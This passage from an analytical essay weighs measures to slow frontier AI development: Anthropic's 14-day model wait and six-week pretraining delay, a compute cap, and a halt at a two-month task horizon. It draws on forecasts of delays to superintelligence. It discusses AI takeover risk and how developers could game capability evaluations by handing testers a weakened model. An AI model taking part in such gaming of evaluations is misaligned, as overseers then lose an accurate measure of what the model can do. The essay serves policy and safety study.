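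Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for that law, which an agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times interprets the gap between that figure and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The 14-day wait also ends on day 15 whether or not the company's monitoring is ready, so it gives time for safeguards without requiring them.

Two other steps came closer to such a requirement. Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and Johnson reports that it may extend the delay of its next pretraining run beyond January if its safety and security work is not far enough along. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

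### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its model of how AI might automate its own development. Lifland, writing for the group, gives figures for two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table also includes a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed two weeks earlier in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also written for the group.

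| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks to AI that does nearly all white-collar work, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months to AI that does nearly all white-collar work, 126 days to superintelligence (60-day wait) |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Not given | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
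| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Not given | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for the waits assume that developers apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that the 60- to 90-day wait would cover every incremental improvement. Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions. The two sets of estimates for the waits agree, but this is weak support for either because both come from the same model.

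The waits slow research so little because it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock explain. Suppose a company uses its models fully, and their potential acceleration rises steadily from 2 to 4 over eight months, or 0.25 a month. With a 14-day wait, the company always works with models from two weeks earlier, whose potential acceleration is about 0.12 lower. At a pace of 3, that slows research by about 4%. A 60-day wait lowers the pace by about 0.5, or 16%.

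The best argument for waits is that they slow the pace more as the feedback gets stronger, even if no one has noticed that the feedback has started. By the same arithmetic, if potential rose by 2 a month instead of 0.25, a 14-day wait would lower the pace by about 0.9. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that limit the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair, but the wait's effect is small.

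*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher. If we are six model generations from losing control, Häggström reasons, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. That calculation assumes no progress during the waits, so it gives a longer delay than the 37 days Gould and Bostock found. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but thinks Anthropic's version is a non-negligible delay and a useful way to practise the technique.

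The six-week training delay looks even weaker as a way to slow progress. Research continued during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the company learned in November and December. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay works better as a way to prepare security. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic got six more weeks to protect weights that did not yet exist and lost a few days of progress towards dangerous capabilities. It reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. A trigger on potential acceleration is supposed to produce this kind of preparation, and Anthropic did it without waiting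 for a test result.

Outsiders can't tell how much of a sacrifice the delay was. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Publishing the planned start dates of large runs in advance would give outsiders a better way to judge, but would mean giving up some secrecy.

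Larsen and Dean's cap limits use more directly. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and companies would shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. Nobody would have to work out how good a model is or what caused a speedup. But the cap slows research by people as well as by AI, and it does nothing about theft. It also depends on the kind of figure that Anthropic withdrew from METR's assessment. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

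### Halting at a two-month task length

A rule could instead use a single test of potential. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting once an independent body judges that a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, has passed two months. The threshold is based on the time a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept, which is about two months. The post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary but argues that a concrete commitment made in advance matters more than the exact number.

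This rule can apply before a speedup happens, and a company can't avoid it by adopting the model slowly, choosing a favorable baseline or disputing what caused a speedup.

Measuring a two-month horizon would be hard, however, because testers need tasks that take people about that long. Thirty such tasks, each done once by one person, would take five years of skilled work, and new models would arrive long before the work was finished. Testers would have to extrapolate from shorter tasks or estimate how long the long ones take.

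The rule would also have to state the length in hours, because two months is about 330 hours of work but about 1,460 hours by the calendar. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the post assumes, they would take more than seven months to grow from 330 hours to 1,460.

A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to game the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make this point about a related idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, under which developers would agree not to push pretraining loss below a common limit for now. They note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have a high loss because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a promise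 to write a convincing safety argument. A company could similarly lower a model's measured time horizon by giving testers a version with poor tools. An independent body would help only if it had the model early and could build its own tools.

The more serious problem is that the rule would probably trigger a halt too late. By the post's estimate, preparation would take two years, until the spring of 2028. Even if faster progress cut that to one year, the halt would come months after October 2026, when METR judged that Anthropic's pace had already doubled. A halt also would not protect the model that triggered it, because that model's weights would already exist.

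The two-month mark therefore makes more sense as a last resort, with a much shorter mark for starting work on safeguards. A model with a horizon of one working week (40 hours) would reach two months (330 hours) in about eleven months at the post's rate, or in a little over five months if the pace of progress doubled. Anthropic needed more than seven months to build just one of its safeguards, so a one-week mark would be too late at the faster pace. A mark at one working day would leave about nine months at that pace. In April, Claude Mythos Preview passed thresholds equivalent to forty hours of expert work on two of Anthropic's tests, so a company that adopted such a rule today would probably have to start building at once.
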